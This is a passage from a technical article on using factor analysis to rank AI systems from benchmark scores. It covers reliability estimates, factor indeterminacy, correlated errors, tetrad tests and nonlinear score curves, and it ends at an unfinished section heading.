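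If every system has taken every benchmark, regression and Bartlett scores give the same ranking, because each regression score is 0.875 times the Bartlett score. *Recovering Nonlinear Functions of Latent Variables* shows that the two scores contain identical information when there is one factor. The rankings can differ when systems have taken different benchmarks. Suppose a second AI system has taken only C and scored 1.5. Its regression score is 1.05, below the first system's 1.20, but its Bartlett score is 2.14, above the first system's 1.37. The regression score seems better for a leaderboard, since one good result on a noisy test is weak evidence of high capability.

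The choice between regression and Bartlett scores also matters if the scores go into a further analysis. In simulations, *Two-stage Estimation of Latent Variable Regression Models* (2026) accurately recovered the slope of a relationship between two factors by using regression scores for the predictor and Bartlett scores for the outcome. By the same logic, Bartlett scores suit a study of how capability depends on training computation, and regression scores suit a study of how revenue depends on capability. *Correcting Bartlett factor-score error for latent covariates* (2026) adds that the Bartlett weights do not depend on the variance of the factor. Adding weak AI systems to the collection would therefore change how strongly regression scores shrink, but not the Bartlett weights.

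### Factor indeterminacy

A system's capability equals its regression score plus a remainder, which has a variance of 0.125 and is uncorrelated with all three benchmarks. The statistical model places no other requirements on the remainder, so an analyst could take any quantity that is uncorrelated with the benchmarks, however absurd, scale it to a variance of 0.125 and add it to the regression scores. The result would have a variance of 1, loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and uncorrelated errors, so it would meet every requirement for being the common factor. For example, if the lengths of the AI systems' names happened to be uncorrelated with their benchmark scores, a version of "capability" that correlates 0.35 with name length would fit the data perfectly.

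This problem is known as factor indeterminacy. In 1955 Guttman measured it by asking how different two valid versions of a factor can be. The most different pair comes from adding a remainder in one version and subtracting the same remainder in the other. Their correlation is 0.875 − 0.125 = 0.75, or in general

lowest correlation = 2 × reliability of the regression score − 1

Two normally distributed versions with a correlation of 0.75 would rank about 23% of pairs of AI systems in opposite orders. Peeters points out that two valid versions can be uncorrelated when reliability is 0.5. Benchmark C alone has a reliability of 0.49, just below that level.

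Statisticians have argued about what this means for almost a century. Peeters traces the issue to Wilson, who observed in a review of Spearman's 1927 book *The Abilities of Man* that more than one constructed factor could serve as Spearman's general intelligence. In the 1980s Bartholomew replied that indeterminacy is just uncertainty. On this view each individual has one factor value, the scores narrow it down to a range, and the remedy is to report the range. Maraun disagreed in a 1996 article, siding with those who take the many possible constructions seriously, and the commentaries on his article conflicted sharply. Peeters agrees with Bartholomew that the uncertainty should be reported, but denies that reporting it solves the problem, because the best estimates still lack the properties the model assigns to the factor. In the example their variance is 0.875 instead of 1.

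The dispute has little effect on ranking AI systems, since both sides would attach the same remaining variance of 0.125 to each estimate. It matters more for deciding which of the valid versions of the factor to call "capability". Scores on the three benchmarks aren't enough to decide this, so an analyst who wants to claim that the factor is the ability to do useful work needs evidence from outside the benchmarks.

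A simple precaution is to publish the correlation between the factor scores and the factor, known as the determinacy coefficient. *Coefficients of factor score determinacy for mean plausible values* (2021) repeats earlier advice to report it whenever a study uses factor scores. Here the coefficient is the square root of 0.875, or 0.94. This describes the same situation as the lowest correlation of 0.75, though it sounds more reassuring.

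### More benchmarks shrink the problem

Each additional benchmark adds its own precision to the total if it reflects the same factor and its errors are independent of the others'. This table assumes all the benchmarks are like B, with a loading of 0.8.

| Benchmarks | Reliability of weighted score | Typical error | Lowest correlation between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
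| 5 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.98 |

*How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?* (2023) treats 50% of shared variance between factor scores and factor as a bare minimum, and 80% or 90% as a more reasonable target. The running example passes 80% but not 90%. Adding benchmark D (loading 0.6) would raise the shared variance only to 88%, while adding a second benchmark as good as A would raise it to 92%.

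Peeters proves that indeterminacy disappears completely only as the number of indicators goes to infinity. The indicators may be weak, as long as they do not keep getting weaker as more are added. Peeters concludes that factor models suit data with hundreds or thousands of variables, and may not suit traditional questionnaires with a handful of items.

The table above favours using more benchmarks to place individual AI systems on one scale. Hayduk and Littvay (2012), in *Should researchers use single indicators, best indicators, or multiple indicators*, think that one or two indicators of each factor are often enough and that more than three are rarely warranted. But they want to test theories about how several unobserved variables affect one another, so they would rather use extra measurements to add variables.

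### Small numbers of AI systems

Everything so far assumes that the analyst knows the true correlations. With 30 AI systems, the sample correlation between B and C will typically differ from its true value of 0.56 by about 0.13. Suppose it is 0.46 and the other two correlations are exactly right. The triad formula then gives A a reliability of 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.46 = 0.99 instead of 0.81. If it is 0.66, the formula gives 0.69.

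In a real sample, all three correlations contain sampling error. These errors tend to be in the same direction because the correlations come from the same AI systems, so they partly cancel in the formula. The next table gives approximate figures for the estimated reliability of A, assuming normally distributed scores.

| AI systems | Typical error | Range of 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.16 | 0.55 to 1.19 |
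| 100 | 0.09 | 0.66 to 1.00 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.72 to 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.76 to 0.87 |

With 30 systems, then, the estimate can hardly distinguish a mediocre benchmark from a perfect one, and some estimates are impossible values above 1 (the Heywood cases described earlier).

These errors also affect the weights. If the estimated correlation between B and C is 0.46, benchmark A looks almost free of noise and receives nearly all the weight. The weighted score's estimated reliability is then 0.99, but its true reliability is 0.82, lower than the 0.845 of a plain sum. If the estimated correlation is 0.66, benchmark B looks like the best of the three, and the weighted score has a true reliability of 0.85, about the same as the plain sum. An ordinary error in one correlation is therefore enough to remove the benefit of weighting. With a few dozen AI systems and no sign that one benchmark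 is far noisier than the others, equal weights are a sensible choice.

The diet study from the previous section, *Validation of a Semi-Quantitative Food-Frequency Questionnaire for Dutch Pregnant Women*, shows this instability in real data. To see how much chance affected their results, the researchers drew 1,000 samples of 80, with replacement, from the 80 women with complete measurements, and recalculated the coefficients each time. For folate in red blood cells, the questionnaire's estimated correlation with true intake was 0.86, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 1.00. Squaring these figures gives a reliability of 0.74, with an interval from 0.03 to 1.00 that covers nearly the full possible range.

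### Weak identification

The interval for folate is so wide partly because the questionnaire's correlation with the blood measurement was only 0.09, and could easily have been zero. This is the weak identification described earlier, where loadings are so close to zero that the data barely determine the noise levels. Cox measured its effects in simulations with 500 observations each, many more than most comparisons of AI systems have. A factor with a variance of 1 drove three indicators, each with an error variance of 1. The first two had loadings of 1, and Cox varied the third loading.

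| Third loading | Average length of 95% interval for the factor's variance |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.8 |
| 0.22 | 1.8 |
| 0.045 | 3.7 |

The first indicator has a total variance of 2 and a true reliability of 0.5. An interval 0.8 long for the factor's variance therefore gives an interval about 0.4 long for the reliability. An interval 3.7 long is useless, because the factor's variance must lie between 0 and 2.

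Two fairly poor indicators can cause this problem as much as one very poor indicator can, because it depends on the product of the first indicator's covariances with the other two. When Cox gave the second and third indicators loadings of 0.21 each, the average interval was 3.5 long, nearly as long as with loadings of 1 and 0.045.

Because the usual tests are invalid in these cases, Cox rewrites the statistical model so that every parameter except one is a variance or covariance that the data determine well. The analyst then tests each possible value of the remaining parameter and keeps those the test does not reject. In the simulations, the simplest of these tests rejected a true hypothesis in about 6% of samples when the third loading was zero, close to the intended 5%.

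Finding a common factor also doesn't guarantee that the noise levels can be determined. Two standard criteria for choosing the number of factors selected one factor in every simulation where the second loading was 1, even when the third was exactly zero and no method could have determined the noise levels. Cox recommends checking the covariances for weak identification, rather than the estimated loadings, because those estimates are unreliable when identification is weak. For AI benchmarks, this means checking that all three correlations are clearly different from zero before applying the triad formula.

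### Missing scores

Few AI systems have scores on every benchmark. If the loadings and error variances are known, the analyst can simply leave any benchmark with a missing score out of the sums in the formula for estimated capability. The estimate is then less precise, and how much less depends on which score is missing.

| Benchmarks taken | Remaining variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.125 | 0.35 |
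| A and B | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| A and C | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| B and C | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| A only | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| C only | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The capability of a system scored only on benchmark A is estimated more precisely than that of a system scored on both B and C. Leaderboards that require a minimum number of benchmarks would do better to require a minimum precision.

Missing scores do more harm to the estimates of the noise levels. The triad formula needs three correlations, which can come from different AI systems. Suppose 100 systems have taken A and B, another 100 have taken A and C, and a third 100 have taken B and C. The analyst can calculate all three correlations even though no system has taken all three benchmarks. But the errors in these correlations are independent, so they don't partly cancel as they would if the same systems had taken all three. The typical error in A's reliability is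 about 0.14, compared with 0.09 for just 100 systems that have each taken all three benchmarks. If no system has taken both B and C, their correlation is unknown, and adding systems with other pairs of scores cannot provide it. This matters for real capability indices, which are built from sparse tables of scores.

Why scores are missing also matters. Dunson and Crainiceanu remark that missing values are straightforward to handle if they are "missing at random", meaning that whether a score is missing may depend on the scores that are present but, given those, not on the missing score itself. Even then, the analyst has to use the incomplete records. Suppose every AI system takes A, and only those that score above average on it go on to B and C. If scores are normally distributed and the analyst keeps only the systems with all three scores, the triad formula gives reliabilities of 0.61, 0.46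 and 0.32 instead of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49, however many systems there are. A maximum likelihood analysis that also includes the systems that took only A would recover the correct values.

No such remedy exists if developers withhold scores because they are low. Suppose developers report a score on B only when its error is positive. The average error in the published B scores is then 0.48 standard deviations, and the estimated capability of a system with all three scores is too high by 0.13 on average. Correcting for this would require knowing how developers decide what to publish, which can't be determined from the published scores.

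## What happens when benchmark errors are correlated, and can the data reveal it?

Suppose benchmarks A and B use multiple-choice questions and C does not. Some AI systems are better than others of equal capability at ruling out wrong options, and this skill raises their scores on both A and B. Capability does not explain the skill, so its effect is part of the error in both scores. The errors on A and B are therefore correlated, which violates an assumption of the triad formula.

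### The size of the bias

The derivation of r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂ dropped the term e₁e₂ because its average was zero. If the errors of benchmarks 1 and 2 have a covariance of c, that term averages c instead:

r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂ + c

The other two correlations stay the same. Putting all three into the triad formula gives

estimated reliability of 1 = λ₁² + c × λ₁/λ₂

estimated reliability of 2 = λ₂² + c × λ₂/λ₁

estimated reliability of 3 = λ₃² × λ₁λ₂ / (λ₁λ₂ + c)

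A positive c therefore makes benchmarks 1 and 2 look better than they are and benchmark 3 look worse. If the multiple-choice skill accounted for 10% of the variance on each of A and B, c would be 0.10 and their correlation would rise from 0.72 to 0.82. The last two columns show how the weights in the best weighted score would change.

| Benchmark | True reliability | Estimated reliability | Share of weight if errors are independent | Share of weight from the biased estimates |
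|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.92 | 57% | 74% |
| B | 0.64 | 0.73 | 27% | 19% |
| C | 0.49 | 0.43 | 16% | 7% |

C loses more than half its weight, even though it is the only benchmark whose error is independent of the others. An analyst who knew about the shared skill would instead raise C's share to 21%, because A and B are partly redundant. The biased estimates also overstate the reliability of the weighted score, putting it at 0.94 when it is 0.84.

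The same covariance distorts the estimates proportionally more when the benchmarks are poor. If all three had loadings of 0.5, a c of 0.10 would raise the estimated reliabilities of the first two from 0.25 to 0.35 and lower the third's to 0.18. With good benchmarks, a large c is more likely to show up as an impossible estimate. In the running example, A's estimated reliability exceeds 1 (a Heywood case) once c is above 0.17.

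The covariance can also be negative, for instance if developers who prepare their systems for A have less time to prepare them for B. The formulas still apply, and A and B then look noisier than they are.

### Why three benchmarks cannot reveal it

The biased estimates fit the data perfectly. Their square roots, 0.960, 0.854 and 0.656, are the estimated loadings, and the pairwise products of these loadings are 0.82, 0.63 and 0.56, which match the observed correlations. The model is just-identified, meaning that it has six equations for six unknowns and no extra equation to test its fit. Drton, Sturmfels and Sullivant (2008), in *Algebraic Factor Analysis*, prove that a one-factor model implies no equation among the covariances of three variables.

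If the analyst allows for an error covariance between A and B, there are seven unknowns, and many solutions fit equally well. Every row of this table reproduces the correlations of 0.82, 0.63 and 0.56.

| Error covariance of A and B | Reliability of A | Reliability of B | Reliability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.84 |

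Once the covariance exceeds 0.26, C is the best of the three benchmarks instead of the worst. An analyst with only three benchmarks should probably publish a table like this one and say which rows seem plausible given what the benchmarks contain.

### Tetrad conditions

With a fourth benchmark, D, that has a loading of 0.6 and an independent error, there are three ways to split the benchmarks into two pairs. Each split gives a product of the two pairs' correlations. If there is one factor and all the errors are independent, each product contains all four loadings once, so the three products are equal. These equalities are called the tetrad conditions, and any two of them imply the third.

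| Product of correlations | Independent errors | Errors of A and B covary by 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| AB × CD | 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.302 | 0.82 × 0.42 = 0.344 |
| AC × BD | 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.302 | 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.302 |
| AD × BC | 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.302 | 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.302 |

The shared error raises only the product that contains the correlation between A and B. Another warning sign is that the triad formula gives inconsistent estimates of A's reliability, which are 0.92 when the analyst uses B and either C or D, but 0.81 when the analyst uses C and D.

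With p benchmarks, there are p(p − 1)/2 correlations and p loadings to explain them, which leaves p(p − 3)/2 conditions to test. There are none for three benchmarks, two for four, five for five and 35 for ten. Drton and colleagues prove that every equation a one-factor model implies among the covariances follows from the tetrads. They also correct a textbook claim that five well-chosen tetrads are always enough for five variables, which holds only if none of the covariances is zero.

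An analyst can test a one-factor model on four benchmarks at a time. Drton and Xiao (2009), in *Finiteness of small factor analysis models*, prove that the model fits a whole set of variables exactly when it fits every group of four. Ten benchmarks have 210 such groups. This helps when scores are sparse, because few AI systems have been scored on all ten benchmarks but many may have been scored on a particular four. But Drton and Xiao note that nobody had yet worked out the statistical theory for combining so many small tests.

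### Which benchmarks share the error?

In the example, only AC × BD = AD × BC holds. This could be because the errors of A and B are correlated, because the errors of C and D are correlated, or because A and B measure one ability and C and D measure another. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012) shows that exactly one of the three equalities holds when two indicators reflect one unobserved cause and the other two reflect another. All three explanations reproduce the six correlations perfectly.

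| Explanation | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of A and B covary by 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Errors of C and D covary by 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| A and B reflect one ability, C and D another, and the two correlate 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

The figures are reliabilities, and in the last row each is the share of variance that the benchmark's own ability explains. The last row's explanation can be restated as either of the first two. If "capability" means the ability that C and D measure, then A and B share something extra with a covariance of 0.10, as in the first row. If it means the ability that A and B measure, the result is the second row. The correlations can't show whether the extra part is an error or an ability, because that depends on what the analyst wants to measure.

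A fifth benchmark, E, can help distinguish an error shared by A and B from one shared by C and D, if the analyst is confident that E shares no error with the other four. If A and B share an error, the conditions fail in every group of four that contains both, but hold in the groups A, C, D, E and B, C, D, E. If C and D share an error, the conditions fail in those two groups.

Curved relationships between the scores and the factor can produce the same pattern. *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four scores, independent errors and one common factor, in which two of the scores also depend on the square of the factor. The squared terms add to the covariance between those two scores, as a shared error would, so a tetrad condition fails. The paper also reports cases in which the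 classical condition holds even though one factor cannot explain all the dependence among the scores. Its test allows for curvature by transforming two of the scores before comparing them.

### How many AI systems the test needs

In real data, the products will differ by chance even if every condition holds. Drton and colleagues therefore divide the difference between two products by its standard error, which they estimate with a formula Wishart published in 1928, and compare the result with a normal distribution.

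In the example the true difference is 0.042, but with 100 AI systems and normally distributed scores, the standard error of its estimate is about 0.06. Testing both conditions together at the usual 5% level would detect the shared error in only about 10% of such samples. An 80% chance of detecting it would take roughly 1,600 systems. A one-factor model's good fit to the scores of a few dozen systems is therefore very weak evidence that the errors are independent, and a bias large enough to halve C's weight would usually go unnoticed.

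The number of systems needed to detect a shared error depends heavily on the comparison benchmarks. The gap between the products equals c multiplied by the correlation between C and D, here 0.10 × 0.42. If C and D both had loadings of 0.9, the gap would be 0.081 and fewer than 200 systems would be enough to detect it. An analyst who suspects that two benchmarks share an error should therefore test them alongside the two most reliable benchmarks that share nothing beyond the capability factor with the suspected pair or each other.

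Adding benchmarks also means testing many conditions at once. *Algebraic tests of general Gaussian latent tree models* (2018) tests all the tetrads of a one-factor model together. Drton and colleagues describe a simpler method: demanding stronger evidence from each condition as the number of conditions rises. A joint test can be unreliable in small samples. In simulations reported in *Bootstrapping a Test Statistic for Vanishing Tetrads* (Bollen and Ting, 1998), the distribution of the test statistic departed further from theory as the sample shrank and the number of tetrads grew. A joint test of 35 conditions on 30 AI systems would have both problems, a small sample and many tetrads.

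### Shared influences that pass every test

Tetrad conditions can detect an influence that affects some benchmarks more than their loadings predict, but not one that affects all of them in proportion to their loadings. Suppose familiarity with exam-style questions raises every covariance between benchmarks by 10%. The correlations among A, B and C become 0.79, 0.69 and 0.62, and their estimated reliabilities become 0.89, 0.70 and 0.54. With D included, all three tetrad products rise from 0.302 to 0.366, so they remain equal even though the common factor is now a mixture of capability and familiarity with exam-style questions.

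Exact proportionality would be a coincidence, but the test can barely detect moderate departures from it. If exam familiarity instead accounted for 9% of the variance on each of the four benchmarks, whatever its loading on capability, every correlation would rise by 0.09 and the tetrad products would be 0.413, 0.410 and 0.410. No realistic collection of AI systems would be large enough to reveal a difference that small. The three triad estimates of A's reliability would be 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89, which agree closely but are all too high by at least 0.08. Agreement between the estimates therefore rules out only *uneven* shared influences.

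A fourth benchmark also doesn't solve the earlier problem of a knowledge test that looks like a noisy test of reasoning. According to *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables*, all three equalities hold if three indicators reflect one cause and the fourth reflects another, regardless of how the two causes are related. Suppose D has a loading of 0.9 on knowledge, and knowledge has a correlation of 2/3 with the capability that A, B and C measure. D's correlations with A, B and C will then be exactly those of a noisy test of that capability with a loading of 0.6.

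### Overlapping abilities

Even a perfect one-factor pattern does not require a single underlying capability. In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) argued that Spearman's cases were consistent both with a general ability and with none. Thomson simulated test scores with dice throws, and proposed that each test draws on its own sample from many small, independent abilities. Two tests then correlate because their samples overlap.

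This theory can reproduce the running example with 1,000 unrelated abilities of equal importance. Benchmark A uses a random 810 of them, B a random 640 and C a random 490, and each score is the sum of the abilities used, with no error. A and B share about 518 abilities. Their correlation is the number shared divided by the square root of 810 × 640, which gives 518/720 = 0.72. The same calculation gives 0.63 for A and C and 0.56 for B and C. The triad formula then returns 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49, which in this case are the proportions of the 1,000 abilities that each benchmark uses.

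*Measuring mental capacity* (2013) fits an updated version of Thomson's theory and finds it statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, though the two give radically different accounts of how the brain works. Tredoux (2025) argues instead, in *A Gaggle of g's*, that Thomson's theory reduces to Spearman's ideas from a different starting point. The example gives this view some support. The total of all 1,000 abilities correlates 0.9 with A, 0.8 with B and 0.7 with C, and the benchmarks are uncorrelated once the analyst controls for it. The total therefore meets every requirement for the common factor. The best weights would also be the same, because they would give the best estimate of the total.

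The theories differ about what the total is. In Thomson's account, two AI systems can have the same total but few strengths in common, and no single property of a system causes its scores. The benchmarks must also sample the abilities at random. If the designers of benchmark B borrowed topics from benchmark A, the two would overlap more than chance predicts, and the excess would be a correlated error.

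Correlations alone cannot decide between the two, but other evidence might. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues list objections that Jensen and Eysenck raised against Thomson. One is that some very narrow tests have high loadings, whereas in Thomson's theory a test with a loading of 0.9 has to draw on 81% of all abilities. Researchers could look for narrow AI benchmarks with high loadings. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests examining each individual's expected scores, meaning the scores without chance error. With one common factor, these should lie along a line, while Thomson's theory implies no such restriction. But skills specific to one benchmark also move expected scores off the line, so this approach would work only if all error were due to chance, and it looks unpromising for AI benchmarks.

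### Abilities that reinforce one another

Van der Maas and colleagues propose a third explanation, in which abilities start out unrelated and strengthen one another as they develop. For example, better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn make memory more efficient. They simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The limits on the abilities were uncorrelated, but each ability slightly boosted the growth of all the others. By the end of development, the abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted well.

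With the boost strengths that van der Maas and colleagues chose, each ability is proportional to its own limit plus one fifth of the sum of all 16 limits. That sum is the same for every ability, so it acts as a common factor and makes any two abilities correlate 0.51. When all the boosts are equal, as here, this model implies exactly the same covariances as a one-factor model with equal loadings. Other arrangements are easier to distinguish from a one-factor model. When van der Maas and colleagues made the boosts stronger within four groups of abilities than between them, the data ruled out models with one, two and three factors.

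Reinforcement can also merge two real factors into one. VanderWeele and Batty (2020), in *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects*, consider two factors, at least one of which affects the other over time. Suppose that reasoning stays constant during training and knowledge moves halfway towards the level of reasoning at each stage. If the two start out uncorrelated and equally variable, they correlate 0.71 after one stage, 0.95 after two and 0.998 after four. Scores from the end of training would show a single factor, although knowledge and reasoning are separate and reasoning influences knowledge.

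This result depends on new, independent influences on each ability fading quickly enough, as VanderWeele and Batty acknowledge. In data from a single point in time, finding two factors is evidence that there is more than one, but finding one factor doesn't establish that there is only one. Their main example is research that treats anxiety and depression as a single kind of distress because questionnaires about them yield one factor, although studies over time suggest that each makes the other more likely.

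The rival explanations predict different results when a developer trains a model on one narrow skill. If the benchmarks reflect only a common factor, training on a skill specific to benchmark A should raise the score on A alone. If they draw on overlapping abilities, the training should raise every score that depends on the trained ability. If abilities reinforce one another, the other scores should keep rising as training continues. An analyst would learn more about the cause of the correlations from such an experiment than from any number of additional benchmarks.

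### Allowing for a correlated error

If an analyst knows which two benchmarks share an error, a fourth benchmark is enough to correct the bias. The analyst treats the error covariance of A and B as a further unknown and calculates each reliability without using the correlation between them:

reliability of A = 0.63 × 0.54 / 0.42 = 0.81

reliability of B = 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64

error covariance = 0.82 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.10

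Allowing for correlated errors makes the estimate of A's reliability less precise. With 100 AI systems, its typical error is about 0.13, compared with 0.09 when A, B and C have independent errors, because the calculation now relies on the two noisiest benchmarks. The test is also weaker, because only one of the two tetrad conditions remains. *A Tetrad Test for Causal Indicators* (Bollen and Ting, 2000) shows which tetrads should still vanish when some errors are correlated, so an analyst can test those.

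The analyst can also add A and B together and treat the sum as one benchmark. The triad formula then gives the correct reliability for the sum, 0.79. This is simple and hard to get wrong, but the analyst no longer learns which of the two is noisier.

When more errors are correlated, having as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee identification. Suppose the errors of A and B covary and so do those of C and D. There are ten equations and ten unknowns, yet the reliabilities are not identified. Multiplying the loadings of A and B by 1.05 and dividing those of C and D by 1.05 leaves the four correlations between the pairs unchanged, and the two error covariances can adjust to preserve the correlations within the pairs. Under Kenny's rules of thumb, a factor that stands alone needs three indicators whose errors are uncorrelated with one another, and every other indicator needs at least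 one partner whose error is uncorrelated with its own. This example fails the first rule because any three of the four benchmarks include a pair with correlated errors. The University of Toronto rules let an analyst add benchmarks whose errors are correlated with one another, provided that those errors are uncorrelated with the errors of the benchmarks that already identify the factor.

Three benchmarks with mutually independent errors are sufficient for identification, but not always necessary. Suppose five benchmarks form a ring, where each shares no error with its two neighbours but may share errors with the other two. No three are guaranteed to have mutually independent errors, but r₁₂ × r₃₄ × r₁₅ / (r₂₃ × r₄₅) still equals the reliability of benchmark 1. *The FC1 Rule of Identification for Confirmatory Factor Analysis* (Davis, 1993) gives a sufficient condition that covers very complex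 error structures, as long as each indicator reflects only one factor. A model that fails this condition may still be identified. *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Identification of Confirmatory Factor Analysis Models* (Reilly, 1995) gives a rule that determines whether any model in the same class is identified, and analysts can also apply it to part of a model.

An analyst can't tell from these rules which errors are correlated. It is safer to choose the pairs in advance, based on features the benchmarks share, such as question format, source material or automatic marker. With 100 AI systems, trying each pair and keeping whichever improves the fit most would often pick the wrong one.

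### Bifactor models

An analyst who has the result for every test question, not just one score per benchmark, can fit a bifactor model, in which each question reflects a general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark. Questions from A will correlate more strongly with one another than with questions from B and C. The model attributes the excess correlation to a skill specific to A, which separates that skill from chance.

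But the standard version doesn't remove the bias from correlated errors, because it assumes that the skills specific to A and B are unrelated. The multiple-choice skill would still raise the correlations between A's questions and B's questions, and the model would attribute that increase to the general factor. To prevent this, the analyst has to add a factor for the questions in both benchmarks, and so must already suspect that they share something.

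Extra factors bring their own identification problems. If the analyst has only total scores, a factor that affects only A and B is no improvement on an error covariance, because its two loadings appear only as a product. *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* (2025) gives conditions for recovering the loadings, apart from their signs, when each factor affects only some of the indicators. Even a model that is identified in principle can be hard to estimate. Kenny advises all but the most adventurous researchers to avoid models in which every measure reflects both a trait and a method of measurement. This advice seems relevant to bifactor models, in which every question also reflects two factors.

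### Repeated testing

Retesting with fresh questions, which separates chance from specific skill, also sets an upper limit on a benchmark's reliability. If chance accounts for 10% of the variance on A, the reliability of A cannot exceed 0.90, so the biased estimate of 0.92 must be wrong. With only three benchmarks, this is one of the few ways to discover the problem, but it does not always work. If chance accounted for only 5% of the variance, the limit would be 0.95, and the test would not rule out an estimate of 0.92.

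Repeated testing can also remove temporary shared errors. For example, a fault in the software that runs the tests might lower a system's scores on both A and B on the same day. The University of Toronto's "double measurement rule" allows errors to be correlated within each round of testing but not between rounds, so the analyst can use the correlation between A in one round and B in the other. If such faults accounted for 0.04 of the covariance of 0.10, this correlation would be 0.78 instead of 0.82, and A's estimated reliability would fall from 0.92 to 0.88. The estimate would still exceed 0.81 because the AI system has the multiple-choice skill in both rounds, and retesting on the same kinds of questions will not remove that excess.

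## Must scores be linear in capability?

Correlated errors bias the triad formula even if every score rises linearly with capability. But scores can't keep rising linearly, because they are capped at 100%. If AI systems average 70% on benchmark B and each unit of capability adds 12 points, the linear equation gives a score of 106% for a system three units above average.

### Floors, ceilings and chance

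The usable range is often narrower than 0% to 100%. Random guessing earns about 25% on four-option questions, and mistakes in a benchmark can keep even an excellent system below 100%, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out. Between the floor and the ceiling, analysts usually assume an S-shaped curve. The most common is the logistic curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

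A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a system is expected to score 50%. One unit of capability is now the step that raises a system's expected score from 50% to 73%, rather than one standard deviation among the systems tested. The table shows four such steps on a benchmark with 200 independent questions and no guessing.

| Units above the difficulty | Expected score | Chance error in points | Chance error in units of capability |
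|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.5 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 73% | 3.1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 88% | 2.3 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.9 | 0.53 |

Equal steps in capability add 23, 15, 7 and 3 points. Chance error in points also shrinks near the top, because a system that gets nearly everything right has little room to vary. With a proportion p of correct answers, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/200. But the slope of the curve, p(1 − p), shrinks faster. Dividing the standard error by the slope gives the standard error in capability, shown in the last column. A 95% score has a smaller standard error in points than a 50% score, but its standard error in capability is more than twice as large.

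A skill specific to one benchmark stays the same size in units of capability but adds fewer points as scores approach 100%. If it is worth half a unit of capability, it adds 12 points to a score of 50% but less than 2 points to a score of 95%.

A single error variance per benchmark is only an approximation, and it matters most for the weights. If chance were the only source of error, a score of 98% should get about one fourteenth of the weight of a score of 50%. If specific skills add a typical error of half a unit, it should get about half the weight of a score of 50%. A fixed weight therefore gives a nearly saturated benchmark too much influence on the ranking of strong systems.

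The bias in the triad formula arises because scores are nonlinear in capability. Error variance that differs between systems does not by itself cause bias. *Measurement systems* (Schennach, 2021) distinguishes errors that are independent of the true value from errors that only average zero at every true value. The weaker condition allows larger errors for some systems than for others, and still leaves the errors uncorrelated with capability. If scores were linear in capability, the formula would return the average error variance.

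### How curvature creates a second factor

An easy benchmark is steep for weak systems and flat for strong ones, while a hard benchmark is the reverse. A squared term is the simplest way to represent this:

score = λf + κ(f² − 1)/√2 + error

Here κ measures the bend. It is negative for an easy benchmark and positive for a hard one. If capability f follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1, the term (f² − 1)/√2 also has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with f. The correlation between two standardised benchmarks is then

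r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂ + κ₁κ₂

Two uncorrelated factors would produce exactly these correlations, although there is only one capability. *Nonlinear Factor Analysis* (McDonald, 1967) develops this approach in general form, with curves of higher degree and more than one factor.

Suppose that A and B in the running example are easy, with κ = −0.2, and that C and D are hard, with κ = 0.2. The loadings are still 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

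| Pair | Correlation if scores are linear | Correlation with the bend |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (both easy) | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| C and D (both hard) | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| A and C | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| A and D | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| B and C | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| B and D | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Benchmarks of similar difficulty now correlate too strongly, and those of different difficulty too weakly. The tetrad products become 0.350, 0.260 and 0.260, the same pattern as when A and B share an error. An analyst who fitted two abilities to these correlations would find a correlation of 0.86 between the abilities, and might call them "basic" and "advanced" skill. An analyst with only A, B and C would estimate C's reliability at 0.40, although capability explains 53% of C's variance once the bend is included.

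This amount of bend is not extreme, since an S-shaped curve produces about as much if systems average around 70% on the easy benchmarks and 30% on the hard ones, and are spread over most of the curve. Even without error, an easy and a hard benchmark with B's loading and this bend would correlate at only 0.88.

The distortion is much greater for single questions. Suppose that every AI system that answers a hard question also answers every easier one. If 90% of systems answer one question and 10% answer another, the correlation between the two is only 0.11, although both depend only on capability. Combining many questions of varied difficulty into one score removes most of this distortion. McDonald repeats the familiar observation that correlations do not change "much" when a variable is stretched without changing the order of its values. The changes of 0.04 in the table are consistent with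 that, but they are still large enough to break a tetrad condition.

### Difficulty factors in psychology

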